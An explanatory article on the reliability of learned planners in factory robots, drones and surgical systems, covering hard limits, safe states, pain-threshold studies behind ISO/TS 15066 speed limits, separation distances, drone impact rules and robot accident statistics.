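# Reliability of AI systems in factory robots, drones and surgical systems

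## Learned planners, hard limits and why nearly right can injure

Factory robots, drones and surgical robots sense their surroundings and move under computer control. For most of their history, people either programmed the movements in advance, as with a welding arm that repeats a set path, or steered the machine live, as with a surgical robot that copies the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. In the 2020s developers began to use learned planners for part of this work. A learned planner is a trained neural network that proposes a robot's movements, usually from camera images and often from a written instruction. It produces either a path or one command after another.

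To be reliable, such a machine should finish its task and stay within limits on force, distance, speed and position that keep people from being hurt. An arm that fetches the right part but strikes a worker's hand would still count as a success in a test that measures only task completion. To show that the whole machine stays within its limits, engineers instead draw evidence from measurements on people, accident records, benchmarks, hardware trials, mathematical proofs, failure statistics and certification.

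### From sensing to motion

A robot arm might pick metal brackets out of a tray while a person works at the same bench. Its cameras, force sensors and joint encoders (which measure the angle of each joint) supply raw readings. Software combines them into a state estimate, which estimates where the arm and the things around it are and how they are moving. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts the next state from a model of the motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The planner uses the state estimate, or the raw images, to propose a movement. A low-level controller turns the movement into torques, the motors apply them, and the sensors measure the result. These steps can run at very different speeds. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot hand whose planner ran 10 times a second on top of a position controller that ran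 1,000 times a second.

For a jointed arm the survey gives the controller's rule as

torque = K × (desired angle − actual angle) + B × (desired speed − actual speed) + f,

where K is stiffness, B is damping, and f compensates for gravity, friction or contact loads. The first term acts like a spring, and this is where a small planning error can become a large force. Suppose the state estimate puts the bench top 10 mm too low, so that the planner sets a target 10 mm inside the wood. If the gripper behaves like a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses down with a steady 20 newtons. At 20,000 newtons per metre it presses with 200, roughly the weight of a 20 kg sack. The error in the plan is the same 10 mm in both cases.

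Trained networks are now used at every stage of this chain. In estimation, Gao and colleagues report that a network that fills in the depth readings cameras miss on transparent objects raised a two-fingered gripper's success on such objects from 12% to 72%, which suggests how much a bad estimate can harm later stages. In planning, a policy is a network that maps what the robot senses directly to its next action, and a vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Some of these models have two stages. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a design in which a larger network proposes waypoints and a smaller one, with 300 million parameters, turns each waypoint into motion. The smaller network also receives the image and language features, so ordinary training does not force it to follow the waypoints, and checking the waypoints alone does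 not verify the motion. In control, many policies still pass their output to a conventional controller, though on walking robots a network often does the balancing too.

An engineer can run a programmed robot's path once, measure it, and expect the same path tomorrow. Many learned policies are less predictable because they sample their actions from a probability distribution learned from demonstrations. π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, starts from random noise and reshapes it in ten steps into a sequence of 50 actions, so a different draw of noise can give a different sequence for the same scene. Developers want this variation because, if half the human demonstrators passed a post on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average would steer into the post. On an insertion task with 1 mm of tolerance, Gao and colleagues cite 83.3%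 success for a method that can represent several distinct strategies, against 6.7% for one that predicts the average.

Because these planners generate actions by random sampling, one successful run is evidence about only one sample. Fixing the noise does not restore the predictability of older systems, because no two camera images are identical. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planners that sample whole paths, notes that raw samples generally fail to respect limits on the machine's state and commands, and may not even describe a motion the machine could perform. According to *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a policy trained by imitation also has no representation of what its action will cause and no built-in mechanism to abstain.

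### Hard limits and soft constraints

A hard limit is a bound that must hold at every moment, such as a maximum contact force or a minimum distance to a person. A violation is any moment when the machine is outside the limit, whether or not harm follows. A soft constraint can be broken, but breaking it carries a penalty during training or planning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), which covers training by trial and reward, writes the minimum distance as distance(s_t) ≥ d_safe, where s_t is the state at time t and d_safe is a safety margin. This inequality is meant to exclude collisions altogether, even while the robot is still learning, whereas a penalty only makes them rarer.

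Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety guarantees by strength. Let c be a number that is zero or negative while the machine is within its bound; for a force limit, c is the actual force minus the maximum. The strongest guarantee is that c ≤ 0 at every time step. A weaker one is that c ≤ 0 holds at each step with at least a stated probability. At the weakest level, the designer lets c rise above zero with a penalty, or limits only the expected total of violations over a whole run. An expected limit of 1 unit per run allows a policy that has no violations in 99 runs and 100 units of violation in the hundredth. This may be acceptable if the violations are scratches on a tabletop, but plainly isn't if they are excess pressure on an artery.

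*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with an aircraft's attitude, and soft limits where the bound expresses a preference or the machine can recover, as from a minor speed overshoot. The review also notes the drawbacks of hard limits, which require an accurate model of the machine and a tolerance for cautious behaviour.

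A machine can still violate a hard limit. The limit applies to the true distance to the worker's hand, but the software has only an estimate of that distance. Brunke and colleagues leave out the problem of estimation, as does much of the theory. Momentum can also carry a machine past a limit. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 cm to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If it is 5 cm from a boundary and moving towards it at that speed, it is still inside its position limit but can no longer avoid crossing it.

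### Kinds of violation

Huang and colleagues require a planned path to have safe states, commands that the motors can deliver, and a sequence of states that the laws of motion allow. A machine working near people can also go wrong through contact, balance, timing or order.

| Kind of violation | Example | Can the machine recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator limit (torque, speed) | A planner asks a factory arm's joint for more torque than its motor can deliver | Usually: the motor saturates and the arm lags behind its path |
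| Motion the machine cannot follow | A drone's path contains a right-angled turn at full speed | Yes, if the wider curve that it really flies is free of obstacles |
| Loss of separation, or collision | A factory arm comes closer to a worker than the minimum distance | Lost separation, yes, while room to stop remains; an injury from a collision, no |
| Excess contact force or pressure | A surgical instrument presses too hard on the bowel wall | Yes, until the tissue tears |
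| Loss of balance or lift | A drone whose rotors can lift twice its weight tilts past 60°, and their upward thrust drops below its weight | Only with enough height left to level out |
| Entry into a forbidden region | A drone strays into an airport's approach path; an instrument tip enters an artery | The drone can usually leave again; the artery is already open |
| Late response | A factory arm starts to brake after a hand has entered its path | Only if some free distance is left |
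| Wrong order of steps | A surgical robot cuts an artery before clipping it | No: a clip applied afterwards can limit the bleeding, but the cut stays |

Recovery depends at least as much on the surroundings as on the kind of error. One violation can also cause another. For example, an arm at its torque limit brakes more slowly than the plan assumes, so it travels further before stopping, and a seemingly harmless actuator limit leads to a loss of separation.

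Delay is easy to underrate because a command can be correct for the moment the camera took its picture but out of date when the robot carries it out. When π0 runs at 50 actions a second, it executes 25 before it plans again. During that half second, new images do not change the plan unless something interrupts it, though faster control loops underneath can still react. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 cm in that time. Delay alone can change how well a policy performs. Gao and colleagues cite real-robot tests of OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, in which storing the weights at 8-bit precision cut task success from 71.3% to 58.1%, while coarser 4-bit precision did not reduce it. The model's developers attribute the drop to the 8-bit version's slower computation.

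Limits on force, speed and position may not catch movements made in the wrong order, since each movement may stay within them. The survey recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that looks for such errors directly. Analysts go through each command and ask what happens if the controller omits it, issues it when it is unsafe, issues it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration.

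### Why nearly right is not enough

Harm often begins at a threshold. An instrument tip can pass 1 mm from an artery without damaging it, but a tip just over 1 mm closer cuts it open. Useful work tends to take place near such thresholds. Surgeons dissect beside blood vessels, and a robot that hands a part to a person has to come within reach of that person's fingers. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does unless we also know how far away the threshold was.

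Training lowers average error. The planner that Huang and colleagues start from learns by minimising the expected squared difference between the network's output and a target computed from the training paths. Suppose one policy is always 1 mm off, while another is exact in 999 actions out of 1,000 and 20 mm off in the remaining one. The second has a lower mean error (0.02 mm against 1 mm) and a lower mean squared error (0.4 against 1), but only the second can reach a nerve 5 mm from the intended cut. Average error is a poor guide even to ordinary success. Gao and colleagues report that, across six versions of a robot policy, low action error on recorded demonstrations had a correlation of only 0.31 with success on the real robot, compared with 0.92 for success in a well-matched simulation.

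Small error rates also add up over many actions. If a policy keeps 99.9% of its actions within limits and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 50 actions a second, 1,000 actions take 20 seconds. An eight-hour shift at that rate contains 1.44 million actions and about 1,440 expected violations. To reduce the chance of any violation during the shift to 1%, the violation rate would have to fall to about 7 per billion actions.

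The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that violations are independent. Actions from one draw share their errors, so violations are likely to come in bunches. If they come in tens, the same overall rate gives a stretch of 1,000 actions only about a 10% chance of containing any, but each bunch keeps the machine outside its limit for a fifth of a second. Feedback can make errors worse, because a small error moves the robot into a position that no demonstrator visited, where the next error may be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) argues that in some seemingly benign tasks, the imitator's error in use exceeds the error measured on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst-case result and does not describe every task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential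 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) nevertheless takes it as definitive evidence that changes to the learning procedure alone cannot remove the problem, and looks for remedies in predicting several actions at a time and collecting more varied data.

Many small violations do no harm. If engineers set a force limit at half the force that bruises, a 5% overshoot hurts nobody, and a count that gives it the same weight as a crushed finger is misleading. Engineers need to state what harm begins somewhere beyond a limit, and to leave a margin wide enough to absorb estimation error, delay and braking distance. Unless the harm is stated, nobody can tell whether a measured violation rate is alarming or trivial.

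### The safe state

When a planner's proposal is unacceptable, the machine has to do something else, such as enter a safe state, which is a condition it can hold without danger. For an arm bolted to the floor, the safe state is usually standstill. Machinery standards distinguish three ways to stop: cutting power at once (category 0), stopping under control and then cutting power (category 1), and stopping under control with the power left on (category 2). Standstill is not always safe even for a bolted arm, because cutting power may drop a load, and an arm that locks its joints after pinning a hand against the bench keeps the hand trapped.

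The usual safety response, cutting the power, does not work for a walking two-legged robot. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an engineering study from Siemens, that the robot would fall, and the fall is itself a hazard. The robot's safe state is a balanced stand, which requires the balancing software to keep working. Stopping abruptly can also topple the robot, so if one foot is in the air it generally has to finish the step first. On a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, the mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. The engineers cut communication with the robot in 12 trials, and it came to a stable stand every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are far too few to show much about rare falls.

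Whether a walking robot can reach its safe state depends on what it is doing when the stop command arrives. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as stoppable if a fixed fallback controller (a simpler controller that takes over) can bring the robot to a stable stand within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit. The probability of achieving all of this must meet a chosen minimum. In other states, an upright stop may be the wrong aim. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), forcing an upright stop during a fast run, or with both feet off the ground, can be worse than a controlled fall.

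A multirotor drone can hover, but hovering drains the battery and relies on a good state estimate, and a fixed-wing drone cannot hover at all. For both, the lasting safe state is on the ground, in a place where landing hurts nobody. A safe state is even harder to define for a surgical instrument inside tissue. If the instrument freezes, the patient's breathing keeps moving the tissue against it, and if it withdraws with its jaws closed, it may tear what it holds. The right response also differs between a half-finished cut and a half-closed clip, so designers have to define a safe state for each step of the operation.

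## Measurements on people that set force, speed and distance limits

Setting a meaningful limit on contact force requires measuring what that force does to a body. For factory robots, many of these measurements come from volunteers who let a machine press on or strike them until it began to hurt. Engineers then convert these forces into speed limits, because a robot can control its speed much more easily than the force of a collision.

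### Pressing until it hurts

The University of Mainz ran the best-known experiment, with funding from the DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the method. A rig held each volunteer still while a rounded square plunger, 14 mm on a side, pressed on one of 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second, slowly enough for the volunteer to push a button the moment the pressure became painful.

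DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports results for 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66. On the pad of the index finger, the median volunteer reported pain at 58 newtons, the most sensitive tenth at 35 or less, and the least sensitive tenth at 102 or more. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than the other volunteers, while age made little difference.

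The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used this work in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and carried the contact limits unchanged into its 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that pressure limits matter most where an edge or corner touches the body, and force limits where a broad surface does. The pressure limits are based on the Mainz data, while many of the force limits come from older literature. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits for slow, sustained contact, including 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face. Both are above what 90% of the Mainz volunteers could take from the small plunger on the finger pad and the chewing muscle, respectively.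 A robot that touches a person over a small area therefore has to meet the pressure limit as well.

The specification allows at least twice the sustained force for impacts that last less than half a second, because people tolerate a short blow better than a slow squeeze. DGUV (2019) also reports this pattern from earlier literature.

*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that the specification sets its pain limits at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds. A threshold is the load at which pain starts, so three quarters of the volunteers already feel pain at that level. A robot that presses at the limit will therefore slightly hurt most people.

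### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) set out the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They model the robot and the body part as masses m_R and m_H, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v while the person is at rest. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed, m_R v / (m_R + m_H) by conservation of momentum. Compression and force peak at that moment.

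The kinetic energy that has gone into the tissue by then is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. A spring under force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives

½μv² = F²/(2k), and so v = F / √(μk).

When F is the permitted force, v is the highest permitted speed at contact. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the result, including whether the hand bounces off or stays against the robot.

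The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. By this estimate, an arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg tool has an effective mass of 10 kg. For a hand, the specification gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and doubling the sustained limit gives 280 newtons. The reduced mass is then μ = 10 × 0.6 / 10.6 = 0.566 kg, and the speed limit is v = 280 / √(0.566 × 75,000) = 1.36 metres per second, or about 1.4.

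The chest has the same 280-newton limit for impacts as the hand and softer tissue, at 25 newtons per millimetre. Its effective mass is 40 kg, which makes μ = 8 kg and v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 metres per second. This speed is lower than the hand's, even though the chest can store three times as much energy before it reaches the limit (1.6 joules against 0.5), because the hand is light and the robot knocks it aside.

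This advantage disappears if the hand is trapped against a bench. Zanella and colleagues treat a clamped body part as having infinite mass, so μ equals the robot's whole effective mass, and they recommend the sustained force limit for this case. The table shows both calculations for the 10 kg robot.

| Body part | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, clamped (m/s) |
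|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

The hand allows the highest speed of the four when it is free and the lowest when it is trapped. An engineer who assumes the hand is free when the gripper can trap it will therefore set the speed more than eight times too high. The standard permits different forces for slow contact and impact, but according to Zanella and colleagues it uses the same masses for both, and so does not treat the clamped case explicitly. Even the "reduced speed" that ISO 10218-2 prescribes, at up to 0.25 metres per second, can exceed the 0.16 metres per second in the table.

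In the model, force peaks a quarter of an oscillation after first contact, at (π/2)√(μ/k), which is about 4 milliseconds for the free hand and 28 for the chest. A policy that issues 50 actions a second has 20 milliseconds between actions, so the force on the hand peaks before the next action is due, and the arm must therefore be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

The robot's effective mass is harder to determine than the formula suggests because it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Using half the moving mass is often too cautious, but Zanella and colleagues note that in some postures the true value is higher than this estimate. If it were 20 kg instead of 10, the chest limit would drop from 0.63 to 0.48 metres per second, while the limit for the free hand would barely change, from 1.36 to 1.34. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to use this dependence with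 a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In simulation this allowed higher speeds under the same limits, but on a real arm the controller would have to act within the few milliseconds of the impact.

### The margin between pain and injury

The usual argument for pain limits is that pain starts well before injury. In the Mainz experiment, 12,047 measurements produced 16 small bruises. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, cite earlier work in which causing the first injury took about three times as much force as causing the first slight pain. Zanella and colleagues add a practical reason for using pain limits, since there are hardly any data on mild injuries. Injury research relies mostly on corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents, none of which reliably show when a living person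 starts to bruise.

For a long time nobody had checked whether limits based on pain prevent injury. *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries* (2023) reports a direct test in which a pendulum struck 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm. Over several weeks the experimenters raised the intensity until bruising or swelling appeared. They then took the level that would injure the most vulnerable quarter of people and compared it with existing pain limits. The pain limits gave suitable protection, "albeit not for all body locations". That is a good result for blunt blows to the arm, but a factor of three on average doesn't guarantee a margin at every point on the body.

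Later pain studies have also found lower values than those in the specification. Han and colleagues swung a pendulum of about 13 kg against the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. They started at 0.8 metres per second and increased the speed in steps of 0.1 until each man reported pain. The table compares their 75th-percentile results with the specification and with an earlier experiment that strapped the body part in place.

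| Source of the limit | Upper arm (N) | Thigh (N) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066, impact | 300 | 440 |
| Han and colleagues, cylinder of 40 mm radius | 272 | 311 |
| Han and colleagues, wedge with a 5 mm edge radius | 168 | 255 |
| Earlier experiment, body part strapped, 30 mm pad | 115 | 204 |

Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so lowering the limit from 300 newtons to 115 would cut a robot's speed near an upper arm by 62%. Han and colleagues attribute the spread in force figures mainly to the shape of the contact and whether the limb could move. Their own tests reddened the skin in 2 of 148 cases and bruised nobody, so the lower figures are evidence that the specification allows more pain than intended, but only indirect evidence that it allows injury.

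The size of the contact area may be a bigger problem. Lucas and colleagues pressed aluminium squares of 7, 14 and 24 mm against the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the small square, 64 with the medium one and 32 with the large one. The large square has almost three times the area of the medium one but needed half the force to cause pain. The medium square had the highest threshold at all six points tested, which the researchers cannot yet explain. This conflicts with the assumption that pain depends on pressure alone, so that a larger area always allows a larger force. Zanella and colleagues rely on that assumption when they calculate that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. The result needs repeating, because the study tested only 11 men and used a hand-cranked device. The 14 mm square is the standard size in this field and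 the size of the Mainz plunger, so if the finding holds, the limits come from the contact size that hurts least.

Nearly all of these volunteers were healthy adults, and several studies admitted only men. For *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body. Lucas and colleagues excluded applicants with clotting disorders, and Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes. These exclusions protect volunteers but leave out some of the people most likely to be hurt. DGUV warns that its results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". This gap may be tolerable for a factory workforce, but it is much larger for a robot in a hospital ward or a care home.

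### Crash tests and sharp edges

Before pain limits existed, robot researchers borrowed methods from the car industry. In 2007 Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger published crash tests in which robots struck dummies. They concluded that a robot of any mass moving at up to 2 metres per second could not seriously injure a head that was free to move, as judged by the Head Injury Criterion, a car-safety measure based on the head's acceleration. The contact model helps explain why adding mass to the robot eventually makes little difference. As the robot gets heavier, μ approaches the mass of the head but never exceeds it.

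The threshold for serious head injury is far higher than the threshold for pain, though. With the specification's values for the skull (4.4 kg and 150 newtons per millimetre), the same model gives a peak force of about 1,600 newtons for a very heavy robot at 2 metres per second, while the sustained force limit for the skull is 130 newtons. The criterion also doesn't cover cuts or a head caught between the robot and a wall.

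Haddadin and other colleagues later studied soft tissue. Han and colleagues report that Haddadin's team struck pig tissue, had clinicians examine the damage, and used the resulting combinations of robot mass, speed and shape to control a robot. This approach is attractive because a robot can calculate its own mass and speed as it moves. Checking a force limit instead requires measuring collisions on the finished installation and repeating the measurements whenever the task changes.

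In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) studied hand injuries from sharp objects, for which the standards offer little beyond the advice to avoid edges. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg, tipped with a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 mm thick, onto pig claws (351 tests) and chicken drumsticks (117 tests) at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The damage ranged from marks in the skin to cuts, torn muscle and broken bone. To show how an engineer might use the data, they had a robot push a screwdriver and the edge of a circuit board against pig claws held against a wall, with the robot's arm positioned so that its effective mass was below 2 kg.

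Neither pig nor chicken tissue is a very good substitute for a human hand. Slaughterhouses heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it, and chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. Using both gives a rough idea of the range for skin, but bird bones are hollow, so the drumsticks are weak evidence about fractures. Kirschner and colleagues themselves call for tests on human tissue. *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* presents another substitute, a mechanical forearm, and reports that it responded to impacts much as a volunteer's arm did.

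Speeds that the contact formula permits may still break bones. *Simulation of low-energy impacts on the human hand* (2023), a study focused on heavy industry, reports that relatively small objects can break or dislocate bones in the hand at 1.3 to 1.6 metres per second. The limit calculated above for a free hand, 1.36 metres per second, falls within that range. The two figures are consistent because the formula assumes a blunt contact and a hand that can recoil, but they show how much the limit depends on those assumptions.

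### Stopping before contact

According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), ISO/TS 15066 requires safety measures to either prevent a collision or keep its force and pressure below the limits. To prevent a collision, a laser scanner, light curtain or camera has to detect the person while the robot still has room to stop.

The room needed is the sum of what both parties cover before the robot stands still. Let the person approach at speed v_h and the robot move towards them at v_r. The system takes a reaction time T_r to detect the person and start braking, and then a stopping time T_s. The person keeps walking throughout, the robot travels at full speed during the reaction time, and then it covers its braking distance B. An allowance Z covers errors in the measured positions. The protective separation distance is

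S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + Z.

The usual assumed walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. The braking arm described earlier moves at 1 metre per second and stops in 0.2 seconds over 10 cm. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the person covers 48 cm before the arm stops, while the arm covers 10 cm before braking and 10 cm during braking. Adding a position error of 5 cm makes S 73 cm.

If the computation takes 100 milliseconds longer, both parties travel for that much longer at a combined 2.6 metres per second. This adds 26 cm, and S becomes 99 cm. If the robot could react only when a learned planner finished a half-second batch of actions, the wait could add up to 1.3 metres, which is more than many workbenches allow. That is a strong reason to have something faster than the planner watch for people. (How software can enforce the distance is a matter for the proofs about guards.)

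This calculation depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone who runs in at 3 metres per second needs 1.15 metres in the same example. Because a person can thrust out a hand faster than they walk, standards also add a distance for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it reacts. The position allowance, Z, covers small errors in where the sensor locates the person, but increasing it doesn't help if a camera network fails to recognise the person at all.

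### Drones over people

A person below a falling drone has little chance to move away, so the rules limit the injury it may cause on impact. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on flights over people took effect in 2021. Under this rule, a Category 2 drone must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (14.9 joules) of energy. Category 3 raises this threshold to 25 foot-pounds (33.9 joules) but places tighter restrictions on where the drone may fly. Drones in both categories must have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

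If a 1 kg drone were rigid and passed on all its kinetic energy, it would reach the Category 2 limit of 14.9 joules at v = √(2 × 14.9 / 1) = 5.5 metres per second, its speed after falling 1.5 metres. It would reach the Category 3 limit at 8.2 metres per second, after a fall of about 3.5 metres. From 30 metres up, ignoring air resistance, the same drone would land with 294 joules, about 20 times the Category 2 limit.

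The rule limits injury, however, not the drone's own kinetic energy, so a drone can carry more than 14.9 joules and still comply if it passes on less of that energy than a rigid object would. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, dropped drones onto crash-test dummies and compared them with wood and steel blocks of similar weight. The drones were much less harmful because their plastic frames bent and broke and passed on less of their energy. This result applies to the designs ASSURE tested, but a drone with a stiff carbon frame or a heavy battery at the front could pass on more of its energy, as the blocks did.

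Even the lower drone limit is nearly ten times the 1.6 joules that the contact model allows a robot to transfer to a person's chest. The robot limit is meant to prevent all injury, because a worker may bump into a factory robot often. Regulators accept some injury from drones because a drone should hit somebody only rarely, when something has gone wrong.

### Surgical instruments and living tissue

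Researchers mostly study surgical injuries to internal organs in animals, because they cannot squeeze a healthy volunteer's liver until it is damaged. They also cannot rely on pain as a warning, since an anaesthetised patient feels none and even an awake patient would hardly feel a cut to the bowel. In a typical experiment, researchers grip a pig's organ with a motorised instrument at a known pressure for a known time, then look for dead cells and inflammation under a microscope. This detects damage that a surgeon would not see during the operation, but cannot directly show whether the damage would have healed by itself.

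Surgery has no single force limit like the 140 newtons for a hand. Eye surgeons work on the retina with forces of a few thousandths of a newton, often too small for them to feel, while holding back a liver takes several newtons. The area of contact matters as much as the force. A grip of 5 newtons over half a square centimetre exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the tissue slips until only a tenth of that area is between the jaws, the pressure rises to 100 newtons per square centimetre. Time matters too, because a squeeze that tissue survives for a few seconds may cut off its blood supply if it lasts for minutes. A hard limit for a surgical robot must therefore specify the tissue, the instrument and the duration as well as the force.

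Patients also vary more than factory workers do. Inflammation, radiotherapy, scarring and long-term steroid use can weaken tissue, often in the organ that needs the operation, and experiments on young, healthy pigs miss most of this variation. Surgeons adjust by watching how the tissue gives as they pull on it. A single fixed force limit for a robot would have to be low enough for the weakest tissue it might handle, and might then be too low to hold a healthy organ firmly enough to operate. The robot's force measurements may also be imprecise, because a sensor outside the body picks up friction where the instrument passes through the abdominal wall, and this can hide the much smaller forces at the tip.

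## Accident and incident records from factories, airspace and operating rooms

Accident records show which collisions happened and sometimes how the machine ended up in the wrong place, while pain thresholds and crash tests help predict what a collision would do to a person. The records go back furthest for factory robots, which mostly repeat programmed movements. They are much sparser for drones and surgical systems that rely on newer software.

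### Deaths and injuries around factory robots

The first robot-related death in the United States happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that Robert Williams, aged 25, was fetching parts by hand because of a fault in the automated inventory system. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. Nothing in this account suggests that the machine departed from its normal programmed movement.

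Many later deaths followed a similar pattern. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm a robot was involved. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary, and in 32 cases a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker.

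At least 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance. Seventeen of the descriptions of those deaths include the type of work, and in 12 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Only 10 of the 41 descriptions (24.4%) mention a cell, cage or curtain. Such a mention does not prove that the worker was inside the guarded area, and a short description may omit a cage that was there. Layne therefore treats these shares as lower bounds.

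Fences protect people by keeping them away from robots, but maintenance workers have to go inside. In one case that Layne cites, a worker was on top of a moulding machine's robot, looking for tools, when the machine began its next cycle. In another, a worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. A robot that is waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off, so a stationary robot is safe only if nothing can restart it unexpectedly. Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking the switch, which works regardless of the software that plans the movements.

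The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests the risk per robot fell, but the installation figures are not specific to the United States. The census also had no separate code for robots, so Layne's search missed any death whose description used none of his keywords. Descriptions became longer from 2011, which would have made later deaths easier to find and could hide a decline in deaths.

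Non-fatal injuries are more common, but the number recorded depends on what employers have to report. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which cover injuries such as amputations and those that require a hospital stay. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. A sensor that reliably detects a standing person may still miss fingers reaching into the gripper. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

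Workers' compensation claims also include minor injuries. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) read 2,399 claims that matched their keywords and confirmed that 1,076 involved robots. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most seven days of work. Many of these injuries happened without a robot hitting anyone. Overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, made up 20.6% of claims, and falls, slips and trips made up another 10.6%.

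| Source | Place and period | Cases | Average per year | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 | Death at work involving a robot |
| Sanders and colleagues | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 | 9.6 | Accident causing a severe injury |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 54 | Compensation claim involving a robot |

Ohio alone averaged more than five times as many claims a year as the yearly number of severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found nationwide. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in severity. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, but comparing the danger of Korean and American factories would require matching definitions and the number of robots in each country.

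The robot was caged in 13.9% of the Ohio claims and uncaged in 31.2%, while the other 54.8% did not contain enough detail to tell. Among the claims where the answer is known, 31% involved a caged robot. This does not show which arrangement is safer, because nobody knows how many hours people spent near caged and uncaged robots.

Suresh and colleagues also classify 75.7% of the claims as collaborative. The label mostly seems to mean that a person and a robot worked on the same job, since it covers applications such as welding and assembly from 2001 onwards, long before the newer arms designed to work beside people were common. The figure is therefore probably not the share of injuries from those arms.

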